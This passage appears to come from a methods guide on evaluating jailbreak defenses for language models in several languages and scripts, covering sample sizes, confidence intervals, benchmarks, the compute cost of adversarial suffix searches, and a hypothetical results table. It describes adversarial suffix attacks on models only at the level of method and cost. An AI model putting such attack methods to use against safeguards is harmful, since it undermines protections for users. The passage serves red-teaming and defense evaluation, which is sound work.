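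For harmless prompts, the evaluator usually wants an upper limit on the block rate. A defense that blocked 1% of them would block none out of 300 only 4.9% of the time, so zero blocks in 300 puts the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With one block, the same conclusion requires 473 prompts. Even a good defense may fail to reach zero blocks, since one that blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts has only a 22% chance of blocking none out of 300. The 300 prompts must also all be of one kind. If only 30 of them are romanized, zero blocks shows only that the rate for romanized text is below about 10%.

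Pratap and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for rates near 0% or 100%, where the textbook formula fails. If a model gives no harmful answers in 200, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 1.9%.

### What exists, what it costs and what to keep

TukaBench contains human-edited harmful and harmless requests in seven African languages, and BanglaShield covers one language in two scripts. Minionese has matched pairs in 18 languages but relies on machine translation. Somide's open tool counts tokens, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates sample sizes and corrects for testing many differences at once. None of these includes a collection of native suffixes or a set of models that are trained to refuse and differ only in tokenizer.

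Training those models takes a lot of compute. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 400 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Three runs for each of two tokenizers would take about 2,400 hours, not counting safety training.

Searching for suffixes may take more compute. The longest searches by Chen and colleagues ran for 500 steps with up to 512 candidates per step, or up to 256,000 candidates per suffix. For 600 requests, three scripts and two tokenizers, the total is up to about 920 million candidates. Testing each candidate against a defense that makes ten copies would require ten times as many model runs. The human labeling is a smaller job but harder to arrange. If three native speakers each label 300 answers in each of two languages, at two minutes per answer, they need 60 hours in total.

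A smaller team could test one open model, one defense and one language in two scripts, with the same 200 requests in all four conditions and 300 harmless prompts per script. It should keep the label for confused answers and have two native speakers check about 200 of the judge's labels, because the attack success rate is hard to interpret without both steps. It can drop the tokenizer training and the native suffix search, but then it could not measure the tokenizer's role or the effect of attackers who adapt to the script or the defense. The smaller study would also detect only large interactions.

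### A worked example

The figures in this table are hypothetical. They describe a defense that randomly swaps characters, tested on two models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each harmful or confused percentage comes from 600 harmful requests. The arrows point from the result without the defense to the result with it.

| Tokenizer | Language and script | Harmful answers | Confused answers | Harmless tasks solved |
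|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Serbian, Latin | 50% → 10% | 4% → 6% | 80% → 76% |
| A | Serbian, Cyrillic | 50% → 11% | 5% → 7% | 79% → 75% |
| A | Hindi, Devanagari | 48% → 12% | 6% → 14% | 76% → 66% |
| B | Serbian, Latin | 50% → 11% | 5% → 7% | 79% → 75% |
| B | Serbian, Cyrillic | 49% → 20% | 8% → 10% | 75% → 70% |
| B | Hindi, Devanagari | 40% → 8% | 22% → 50% | 58% → 31% |

Under the defense, Hindi with tokenizer B has the lowest rate of harmful answers, 8%. This combination is also the worst for users, because half the answers to harmful requests are confused and the model solves barely half as many harmless tasks as before.

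With tokenizer B, the defense lowers the attack success rate by 39 points in Latin letters and 29 in Cyrillic. The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 17 if the conditions are independent, so the defense works less well in Cyrillic on this model. With tokenizer A, the difference is 1 point, with an interval from −6 to 8.

These results don't establish that tokenizer B causes the problem. The gap between scripts is 9 points larger with B than with A, but the interval for that figure runs from about −1 to 19. The evaluator would need about 1,400 requests per condition to detect a 9-point difference between the gaps with 80% power.
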